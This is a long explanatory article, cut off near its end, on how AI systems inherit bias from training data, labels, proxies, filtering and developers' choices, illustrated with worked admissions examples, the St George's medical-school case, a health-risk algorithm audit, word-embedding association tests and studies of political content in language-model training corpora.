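# Inherited bias in AI systems: how training data and developers' choices shape what models learn and how they judge ideas

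## What does it mean for an AI system to inherit a bias?

An AI system inherits a bias when its outputs lean consistently in some direction because of the data it learned from or the choices its developers made. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) raise this concern early in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. They write that the digital traces people leave as they travel, shop and comment may contain prejudice, and that models that learn from these traces "may inherit such biases". This was one reason for their survey, which classifies methods for explaining black boxes, meaning models whose reasons for a decision users cannot see or cannot understand. Others included safety, legal liability and the trust that scientists can place in a result. How prejudice passes from data into a model depends on how training works.

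### How training passes a pattern on

A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. In the simplest arrangement, each example pairs a description, such as an applicant's grades and address, with a label, the recorded answer the model should learn to predict, such as "admitted". In the notation of Guidotti and colleagues, a learner takes a dataset of descriptions X and labels Y and returns a predictor b, a function that gives a label b(x) for any new description x. Developers hold back some examples as test data and count how often b(x) matches the recorded label.

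Most current models learn by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, to correct their errors. The model makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how far that prediction is from the label, the answer treated as correct. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. This process repeats millions or billions of times, and no step checks whether the labels are fair or even true.

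Suppose a college has records of 200 past applicants with identical grades, 100 from the north of a city and 100 from the south. Its admissions committee accepted 70 of the northerners and 40 of the southerners. A model is trained to predict these decisions using a common loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual decision. If the model ignores addresses, it does best by giving every applicant a 55 per cent chance of acceptance, and its average loss is about 0.69. If it instead gives northerners 70 per cent and southerners 40 per cent, the average loss falls to about 0.64. Because training reduces the loss, it moves the model towards the committee's gap in acceptance rates.

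The test data will not reveal the problem, because the same committee made those decisions too. Choosing a model by how well it matches those decisions can even make the bias worse. Suppose the college needs a plain yes or no and picks whichever rule matches the most records. Admitting everyone matches 110 of the 200, while admitting every northerner and no southerner matches 130. The committee admitted 70 northerners and 40 southerners, but the rule that looks more accurate admits 100 northerners and no southerners. The psychologist Tessa Charlesworth warned of this kind of effect in Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases* (2026), saying that algorithms can amplify the bias in their data as well as transmit it, because of how developers optimise them.

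Language models learn in the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the text itself contains the answer. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and style, as well as which words tend to appear together. Stereotypes are partly patterns of this last kind. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". Models tended to prefer the stereotyped version more strongly when the relevant words appeared together more often in the training text.

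The regularity need not involve people. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It learned to rely on snow because doing so lowered its loss.

### Three meanings of the word

Researchers often use the word "bias" without defining it. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI which found that 82 per cent gave no working definition. They argue that a bias is always a deviation from some standard, and that writers tend not to state the standard. Stating it separates three things that people mean by "bias".

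In statistics, the standard is the true value. An estimate is biased if it misses in one direction consistently. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, give the example of factory sensors that somebody calibrated wrongly: a model that learns from their readings will predict maintenance needs wrongly as well. Scattered errors in a large dataset mostly cancel out. Errors that all run the same way do not. (Engineers also use "bias" for a constant inside a neural network, which has nothing to do with any of this.)

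In law and ethics, the standard is a rule about how to treat people, and a system is biased if it disadvantages some group without good reason. Bano and Zowghi (2026) describe a simulated recruitment exercise with 300 candidate profiles for software jobs, in which both GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot favoured male profiles, especially for senior roles. Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias too. That seems right only if error is measured against the decision somebody should have made. The college's 70-and-40 model has no error when measured against the records, but it still treats southerners worse.

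In the remaining sense, bias is a tilt towards some views, tastes or ways of putting things. A model might regularly describe a tax in its opponents' vocabulary, or prefer proposals that sound like ones it has seen before. It can do this without getting a fact wrong or denying anybody a job. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that the word "bias" doesn't work here, since a conversation contains no decision to audit and no alternative output to compare it with. They would rather ask what position a model speaks from. Their objection is strong for essays and open-ended chat, but weaker when a model scores or ranks other people's ideas, because then there is a decision, and anyone with access to the model can run it again with a detail changed.

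"Leaning" is a neutral word for a consistent tilt in a system's outputs, whether or not the tilt is an error or unfair. Some systems need their leanings to work. Emory and Grossman note that autocorrect would be useless if it did not prefer "the" to "teh". They also imagine a weighted die used in two settings. A gambler who slips it into a game is cheating, but a class whose teacher has promised better grades for rolling sixes, by any method the pupils can devise, has solved the problem by using it. The die behaves identically in both settings, so we can't tell whether its leaning is objectionable by measuring the die alone. In real cases, people also disagree about which standard of fairness to apply.

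### Where a bias comes from

In 1996, the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published a scheme that sorts biases by origin. They call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. The workshop report *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) summarises the scheme.

Pre-existing bias comes from society, or from the attitudes of the people who commission and design a system. The workshop report cites a study in which software designers sometimes unknowingly produced programs better suited to males. Technical bias comes from the design itself. For example, computerised punch-card voting in the United States relied on extensive written directions, and less educated voters were more likely to misunderstand the system and spoil their votes. Emergent bias appears only once people use the product.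 Much American educational software rewarded competitive play, which put pupils from cultures that value cooperation at a disadvantage.

Friedman and Nissenbaum had in mind programs designed by hand, which could take on a prejudice only through a designer, knowingly or not. A product built by training can pick up a prejudice from text written by many strangers, even if no engineer shares or notices it. Engineers still have plenty of influence, and following the steps of building a language model shows where.

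Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the web and often from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), English made up 42.08 per cent of one late-2025 release of the archive, and Russian, the next most common language, 6.48 per cent. Developers then filter out text they consider poor or harmful, usually with automated tools. One method keeps passages that a small language model rates as probable, which in practice means passages resembling that model's training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters built on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

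Filters meant to remove harmful text can also remove harmless text by or about particular groups. Murray-Rust and colleagues recount that the filter used to build C4, a cleaned-up web corpus, also stripped out African-American English and LGBTQ text. Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for "toxicity", rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective to filter training text and 61 in which they used it to evaluate language models. If a tool wrongly filters out a group's ordinary speech and is then used to grade the model, the model scores well for avoiding that speech.

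Next, in pre-training, the model spends weeks or months learning to predict the filtered text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. To turn it into one, developers do post-training, in which they show the model example answers, reward the outputs that people prefer, and often write down rules for how it should behave. To avoid asking a person about every output, they commonly train a reward model, which learns from human preferences and scores answers automatically. The tastes of the raters, and of whoever wrote their instructions, become part of the training signal. That signal can also come from another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student also imitates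 any leanings in those outputs.

Yahia and colleagues compared the biases of three small models before and after post-training and found modest changes with no common direction. The preference for stereotypes about professions, for example, rose by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9 per cent in Llama 3.2. The study measured the probability a model assigns to a sentence. An assistant's answers to a direct question could still differ considerably after post-training, so the result does not show that post-training leaves behaviour unchanged.

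After training, the company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Most companies keep these private. The user's wording also matters a good deal. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a finding that the framing around a question explains roughly 90 per cent of the variance in models' answers to a political-compass questionnaire, which places people on a map of political opinion. This is a reason to be careful with any claim that a model is simply left-wing or right-wing.

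### Data or choice?

Dividing the sources of bias into training data and developers' choices is useful, but the two overlap. Developers did not write the web's stereotypes, but they chose to use the web, to start from English-heavy archives, and to discard whatever a certain filter rejected. Bano and Zowghi argue that data is not a neutral record, because people decide what to collect, how to label it and whose experience counts. The choice of goal matters too. William Brady, the other researcher in the Kellogg Insight interview, calls any decision to optimise for something a biased one, since the system will amplify that thing over others. A social-media feed built to maximise engagement ends up promoting emotional and moralised posts, whether or not anyone at the company likes them.

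To separate the two influences, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models whose developers had kept the training set-up fixed and varied only the mix of text. The models' stereotypes were broadly alike across the 25 mixes, which suggests that much of the bias is common to any large body of text that developers are likely to assemble. The choice of mix still had effects, but they were hard to predict. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to balance on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by one quality filter raised the stereotype score on one test by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Developers who filter for quality are therefore also making a decision about bias, but they can't predict whether the filter will increase or reduce it.

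Chance also affects a model's biases. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 percentage points, while the overall score varied by only 3.94. The models were small and were tested on pairs of English sentences. Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on the leading commercial models because the developers do not disclose the exact make-up of their training data.

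### Testing a model that judges

Outsiders can test the finished model. Researchers who study how models judge ideas usually test an LLM judge, a large language model used to score or choose between texts such as essays, research proposals or other models' answers. They usually run a paired test, in which they change one detail of the input, keep the rest identical and compare the outputs.

Suppose a foundation asks a model to score a one-page proposal for a cheap water filter from 1 to 10. A staff member submits the page with the line "from a team at Stanford University", then submits the same page with "from a team at the University of Malawi". Language models can score the same text differently each time, so she runs each version 50 times. The Stanford version averages 7.9 and the Malawi version 7.1. Only the line about the university differed, so if the gap is too large to be chance,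 that line caused it. Such a line is a source cue, which is information about who produced a text.

She would need to score a version with no university on it to learn whether the model was marking Stanford up or Malawi down, and many other proposals to learn whether the gap is general. She would still not know where the gap came from. The web text, the raters or the foundation's own system prompt could be responsible, though she could at least test the prompt by running the same pairs with a different one. She also couldn't tell from the test which score the water filter deserved. A foundation that wants the best design will call the 0.8 points a bias, but one that mainly worries about whether the team can finish the work might first want to know more about the two universities.

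## How does a learning algorithm absorb biased human decisions?

Suppose a college has 100 qualified applicants from group A and 100 from group B, whose files are identical except for group. Given the same mix, past panels admitted all of the A's and 70 of the B's, so B's made up 70 of 170 admissions, or 41 per cent. A model that fits these records well will score each A at 1.0 and each B at 0.7, the rates at which the panels admitted them. If the college then admits the 100 applicants with the highest scores, all of them will be A's, and the B share of admissions will fall from 41 per cent to zero.

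Prejudice reaches this model by the most direct route, the recorded decisions. The college could also go wrong by training on a label that measures the wrong thing, by using records with too few B's, or by deleting the group from every file but leaving in a detail that reveals it.

### The St George's admissions program

A London medical school built something close to this in the 1970s. Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, found reading applications slow and hoped a computer would be faster and more consistent than his colleagues. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how the assessors screened applicants and wrote a program to mimic them. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical-journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, adds that he kept modifying the program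 until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program did all of the school's initial selection.

Franglen wrote and tuned the program's rules by hand, so it was not machine learning in the modern sense. But he judged the program the way developers judge a trained model, by how well it matched past decisions, so copying the panel's prejudice counted as a success.

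The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse, and according to IEEE Spectrum, an inquiry by the Commission for Racial Equality found that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added three on average. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes finding an administrator, William Evans, processing applications in November 1986, when Collier was a senior lecturer at the school. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19, which meant an interview. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that the inquiry reported.

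Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The school offered places to three people it had rejected.

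Guidotti and colleagues cite the case as an early example of automated discrimination, though they mistakenly describe the applicants as job-seekers. The example is slightly odd because St George's was less discriminatory than most of its neighbours. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected existing bias. St George's differed from the other schools because its prejudice was written into a program, so anyone with access could change one entry and see how the score changed.

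Few people with access took advantage of this. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

### Deleting the group

Suppose our college deletes the group from its files but keeps surnames, which indicate the group correctly 90 per cent of the time. Of the 100 applicants with A-type surnames, 90 are A's and ten are B's. At the panels' usual rates, all 90 A's and seven of the B's would get in, so the model scores an A-type surname at 0.97. Of the 100 applicants with B-type surnames, ten are A's and 90 are B's. All ten A's and 63 of the B's would get in, so the model scores a B-type surname at 0.73.

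Surname now decides the ranking. The 100 people with A-type names take the 100 places, and ten of them are B's. Removing the group from the files therefore raises the B's' share of places from zero to 10 per cent, far below the 41 per cent under the panels. It also excludes the ten A's with B-type names, whom the panels would have admitted. If the college removed surnames too, and nothing else in the files indicated the group, everyone would score 0.85 and the college would have to draw lots.

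Usually, other data does point to the group. In a 2018 paper reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Joshua Loftus and colleagues note that an address often predicts race fairly accurately and that vocabulary can reveal gender or upbringing. In another article in the reader, Matt Kusner and Loftus argue that this can leave developers with a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data. Guidotti and colleagues mention software that Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. It unintentionally left out minority neighbourhoods, often even when every surrounding neighbourhood qualified.

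A surname can also be more than a proxy for ethnicity. The Independent reported on research from St Mary's Hospital Medical School which found that a European surname predicted a place at medical school better than an applicant's ethnic origin did. Applicants with non-European surnames were significantly less likely to get in at 12 of 28 schools. If selectors react to the name on the form, a model trained with surnames has the information that influenced them, so deleting the ethnicity field does very little to stop it from learning their bias.

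Deleting a field such as race also makes bias harder to detect. After the St George's inquiry, the commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form, because without one nobody could compare the minority share of applicants with the minority share of students. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities requires identifying them.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

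The college might stop using its panels' decisions and instead train a model to predict who will finish a degree in three years. The registry's records are accurate and don't depend on anyone's opinion. But if students from group B more often have to take paid work and need a fourth year, the model will rank them lower again, even if they know just as much when they graduate. Here the bias comes from the developer's decision to use speed as a measure of ability.

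The best-known real case comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing time and appointments, and they use commercial software to predict who needs this most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Outsiders can rarely see inside such software, but the team had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

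The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent. The team found the same pattern in physical measurements, which matters because doctors may diagnose conditions unevenly. At any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

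The software did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, jobs and childcare that make it hard to see a doctor, as well as discrimination and lower trust in the health system. A healthy person and a person who can't get treatment may both have low costs, and a model trained on cost will score them alike.

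To estimate how much this mattered, the team simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. People usually quote this figure, but it depends on how ill each patient turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. For a more realistic comparison, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients that each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

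| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A sensible developer could defend any of these labels, but choosing one over another can nearly double the proportion of Black patients. The choice also involves a trade-off, because a hospital that mainly wants to save money has some reason to prefer the label in the first row.

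Doctors had a chance to correct the scores, because the hospital referred everyone above the 55th percentile to a doctor, who decided whether to enrol them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

The paper reports that the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The team and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the training set-up. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent.

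### What later work on medical algorithms found

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) returned to the same case in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They kept the flawed cost label and examined which inputs a model should have. Using a synthetic version of the patient data that Obermeyer's team had released, they trained one model on 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and another on only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would enrol. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

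This goes against the usual advice to give a model all the information available. Extra features help a model predict its label, but if the label is biased, some of them help by predicting the bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a developer should drop a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is related to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions, or is unrelated to the true outcome. The surnames in our college example fit the second case, because they help predict a panel's decisions but not who is qualified. However, developers who lack data on the true outcome have to assume how a feature relates to it.

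The most recent re-examination, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025), tested a method called AEquity on the three labels in the table to see whether it could identify the biased one from a small sample, before anyone builds a full model. AEquity's developers report that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data, was enough to pick the label with the least bias. However, the test used a case whose answer was already known, and neither this study nor the 2024 one examined software that a hospital was using at the time.

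The inputs to medical models can have the same problem as the labels. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes research in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors of stroke. None is relevant to strokes. They mark people who use a lot of health care, so a model that relies on them may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

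### Too few examples of some people

A model can also go wrong when its labels are fair. Suppose the college now predicts whether students will pass their first year, and its records cover 900 A's and only 50 B's. Half of the A's took an advanced maths course at school. Of these, 90 per cent passed, compared with 50 per cent of the other A's. The B's went to schools that don't offer the course, yet 45 of the 50 passed. If the model's only input is whether a student took the course, it gives all 500 students who did not a 54 per cent chance of passing, because 270 of them passed. That estimate is too low for the B's, 90 per cent of whom passed.

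With 450 B's in the records, passing at the same rate, the estimate would rise to 70 per cent. That is better but still wrong, because without data on the group, or at least the school, the model can't learn that a missing maths course means something different for a B. So deleting the group from the records, which slightly helped the B's when the labels were prejudiced, would hurt them here. The college also has exam results only for students it let in, so it can't check how the B's its panels rejected would have done.

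Developers can easily miss this kind of error, because a group that is rare in the training data is usually rare in the test data too, so mistakes about it hardly affect average accuracy. Pursuing accuracy can even encourage the error. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2023), the developer of a 1998 head-tracking program admits giving it a biased model of skin colour. The developer explains that a program that tracks only white skin will be more accurate than one that has to track the full range of skin colours, and that even scientists who care about fairness can be tempted to choose the narrower program. The skin-colour model was a grid of 12 numbers that a computer had set automatically, and nobody could have seen the bias by reading them.

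In medicine, Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) describes an algorithm for estimating blood oxygen that performed poorly for Black patients, probably because its training data came mostly from white patients. *Toward equitable digital health* warns that a model trained mainly in large city hospitals may do badly with rural patients. More data will not always help, because the instruments can be biased too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy between racial groups, and their readings go into the health records that developers increasingly use for training.

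The Chicago Booth playbook reports that wrongly chosen labels have been far more common than unrepresentative samples in its team's own work. Other auditors might find different proportions, but a developer who responds to every complaint of bias by gathering more data will often be fixing the wrong problem.

### Why rankings and cut-offs amplify a bias

In the first version of our example, the scores of 1.0 and 0.7 described the panels' behaviour accurately. The college excluded the B's by sorting applicants by score, which puts every A above every B whatever the size of the gap. A gap of 0.01 would have had the same effect as a gap of 0.3. If the college had instead held a lottery in which each applicant's chance was proportional to their score, about 41 of the 100 places would have gone to B's, as before. A cut-off can also exclude the B's. If the college interviewed everybody who scored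 above 0.75, it would see all of the A's and none of the B's.

Real applicants differ in other ways, and this weakens the effect. Suppose ability follows the same bell curve in both groups, and the model subtracts a small penalty of 0.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) from every B's score. B's get 44 per cent of the places if the college accepts the top half of all applicants, 37 per cent if it accepts the top tenth, and 31 per cent if it accepts only the top hundredth. The same penalty reduces the B's share more as places become scarcer.

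St George's interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, and the program scored them on academic record as well as name and sex. A 15-point penalty would have made a difference only to candidates near the cutoff for an interview, not to very strong or very weak ones. This helps explain why an estimated 60 people a year lost interviews, rather than every applicant with a foreign name.

Models that label pictures amplify bias for a similar reason. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). The cook was a woman in about 67 per cent of their training pictures of cooking, but the trained model labelled the cook as a woman in about 84 per cent of new ones. When the person in a picture is hard to make out, the model is right most often if it always gives the more common answer, like the earlier yes-or-no rule that admitted every northerner and no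 southerner.

A claim that a model amplifies bias needs a baseline, because the training data may already be more biased than the world. University of California's *Three fixes for AI's bias problem* reports research by Douglas Guilbeault and Solène Delecourt, who searched for dozens of occupations and social categories and found four times as much gender bias in Google's image results as in its news text. In many cases the images were far more skewed than society. The same article says the image generator Stable Diffusion amplifies common gender stereotypes. A generator trained on such images could exaggerate real differences between men and women just by reproducing what it learned.

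Models do not always amplify the bias in their training data. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Melissa Hall and colleagues gave models a simple image-sorting task and introduced biases whose size they controlled. How much the models amplified these biases varied with their size, accuracy and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the thing the model was supposed to identify. Our college is the extreme case, since its files reveal each applicant's group and nothing else that distinguishes the applicants. An employer sorting hundreds of near-identical CVs from people with very different names is in a similar position.

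## What do language models absorb from the text they are trained on?

A language model's only training labels are the next words in the text, so it can pick up attitudes that nobody labeled as attitudes.

Suppose a training corpus (the whole collection of text) has a billion sentences, and 1,000 of them begin "The harbour levy is". An association of shipowners wrote 800 of these, all continuing with "ruinous", and the mayor's office wrote the other 200, all continuing with "fair". If the model gives "ruinous" a probability of 50 per cent and "fair" the rest, its average loss on the 1,000 sentences is 0.69, by the same formula as in the first admissions example. At 80 per cent the loss is 0.50, and at 95 per cent it rises again to 0.64, because each "fair" now adds much more to the loss. Training therefore pushes the model towards 80 per cent, the shipowners' share of the sentences about the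 levy. The shipowners wrote fewer than one in a million of all the sentences in the corpus, but sentences about other subjects, such as football and cookery, have almost no effect on what the model predicts after "The harbour levy is".

A real model uses the same weights for every sentence, so what it learns about the levy also affects its predictions about tolls and port fees. Its predictions also depend on everything earlier in the passage, so a model trained on both sides' writing will learn that "fair" is the more likely word after "The mayor's office insists that the harbour levy is". It learns which opinions go with which topics, speakers and languages, and the wording of a question helps determine which opinion it expresses.

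Post-training can change a model's output without erasing what the model absorbed from its training text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after post-training. The internal pattern that separates partisan positions remained, but it no longer drove the model's output.

### Measuring associations between words

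Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, an older and simpler technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, has 300 numbers for each word, derived from counts of the words that appear within ten words of it. Words that tend to appear near the same words get similar numbers, even if they never appear together. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each word becomes a vector, an arrow pointing in some direction.

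In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test to these vectors. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair concepts, on the theory that they are faster when the two are linked in their minds. Caliskan and her co-authors replaced reaction time with cosine similarity:

cos(w, a) = (w · a) / (|w| × |a|)

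The top line multiplies the two words' coordinates pair by pair and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Given a list A of pleasant words and a list B of unpleasant ones, the score of a word w is

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over B)

In an invented example with two numbers per word, "gift" is (1, 0), "filth" is (0, 1), "rose" is (4, 3) and "wasp" is (3, 4). The arrow for "rose" has length 5, so its cosine is 4/5 = 0.8 with "gift" and 3/5 = 0.6 with "filth", and its score is the difference, 0.2. The score for "wasp" is −0.2. With full lists of flowers and insects, the test subtracts the insects' average score from the flowers' average and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result, d, is an effect size that cannot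 exceed 2.

In GloVe vectors built from 840 billion words of web text, flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size (d) of 1.50. Names typical of European Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names typical of African Americans, with a d of 1.41. Fewer than one in 100 million random regroupings of the names would produce a gap that large. The team found the same bias in names from a field experiment in which employers who received identical CVs offered interviews 50 per cent more often to applicants with European-American names.

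GloVe was trained only on text, so these associations almost certainly came from the text, although the method amplifies patterns that are faint in the raw counts. It learned the associations with names in the same way as those with wasps. In a draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued that a prejudice differs from other regularities only in its harmful consequences, so an algorithm cannot remove it without outside guidance. Some of the regularities are also accurate. The strength of the association between 50 occupations and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States.

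The effect size, d, is easy to misread. If we add 0.5 to every score in the invented case, "rose" gets 0.7 and "wasp" 0.3. Both are now closer to "gift" than to "filth", but d has not changed, because it depends only on the gap and the spread. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that the original test on young and old people's names gave a d of 1.21, which could suggest that old people's names were unpleasant, but both sets were closer to the pleasant words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. The direction of the result on names is therefore more reliable than its size.

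### Counting political documents

A view on migration or welfare takes whole sentences to express, so a word-pair test will mostly miss it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for such views in whole documents. They chose three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training text is public and does not overlap. They drew random samples from each corpus, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. They then had two language models sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, with "neutral" including everything that was not about politics.

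| Corpus | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example answers | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
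| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

These ratios depend on classifiers that are themselves language models, with leanings of their own. Ceron and colleagues checked them against documents that people had labelled. On news articles, the classifiers' recall (the share of relevant items they found) was 59 per cent for left-leaning items and 75 per cent for right-leaning ones. On documents from Dolma 3, it was 81 and 89 per cent. Since the classifiers missed a larger share of left-leaning documents, the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows. Correcting Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 for recall alone would raise it to about 1.9 using the Dolma 3 figures, or 2.25 using the news figures.

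Errors on neutral documents could matter more, because there are so many of them. If the classifiers wrongly labelled just 1 per cent of the neutral pages in Dolma 3 as political, those pages would make up about a sixth of all the pages labelled political, and they could mostly be assigned to the same side. However, a cruder check that used no classifier supports the direction of the imbalance. The team counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet and again found more from the left in the three corpora where this was possible.

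Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models. They put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to each model, such as that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They used 72 wordings of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each wording. From these answers they calculated the model's stance on eight policy issues, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour). For the corpora, they used another language model to identify the documents that supported or opposed each policy. A corpus's stance was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two. A corpus with 300 documents in favour of a policy and 100 against would score 0.5.

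Across seven pairings of a model with a corpus used to train it, the correlation between the model's stances and the corpus's averaged 0.88. That is high, but each correlation was calculated from eight data points. For Falcon 2, the correlation was also 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66, and the interval included zero. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall strength of the stances, so a model that took every stance half as strongly as its corpus would still correlate with it perfectly.

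A more serious problem is that the four pre-training corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. The OLMo 3 base model had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3. Mathematically, any other corpus that correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.96 must correlate with that model at 0.77 or more, even if the model never trained on it. So the match does not show that a model got its stances from its own corpus. Both could reflect opinions common among people who write in English online, including those who produce example answers and ratings. Raters are probably not the whole explanation, because the base models already leaned the same way before post-training, though their answers were less consistent. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and do not claim that changing the data would change the models in proportion.

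### Changing the text

To establish a cause, researchers have to run something like a paired test on the training text itself. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) did this with two encyclopedias in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They first simulated nearly 150,000 conversations in which a user argued a political point, and found that models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones. This held even when both users defended the same position. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, one because it would burden workers and the other because the state was overreaching.

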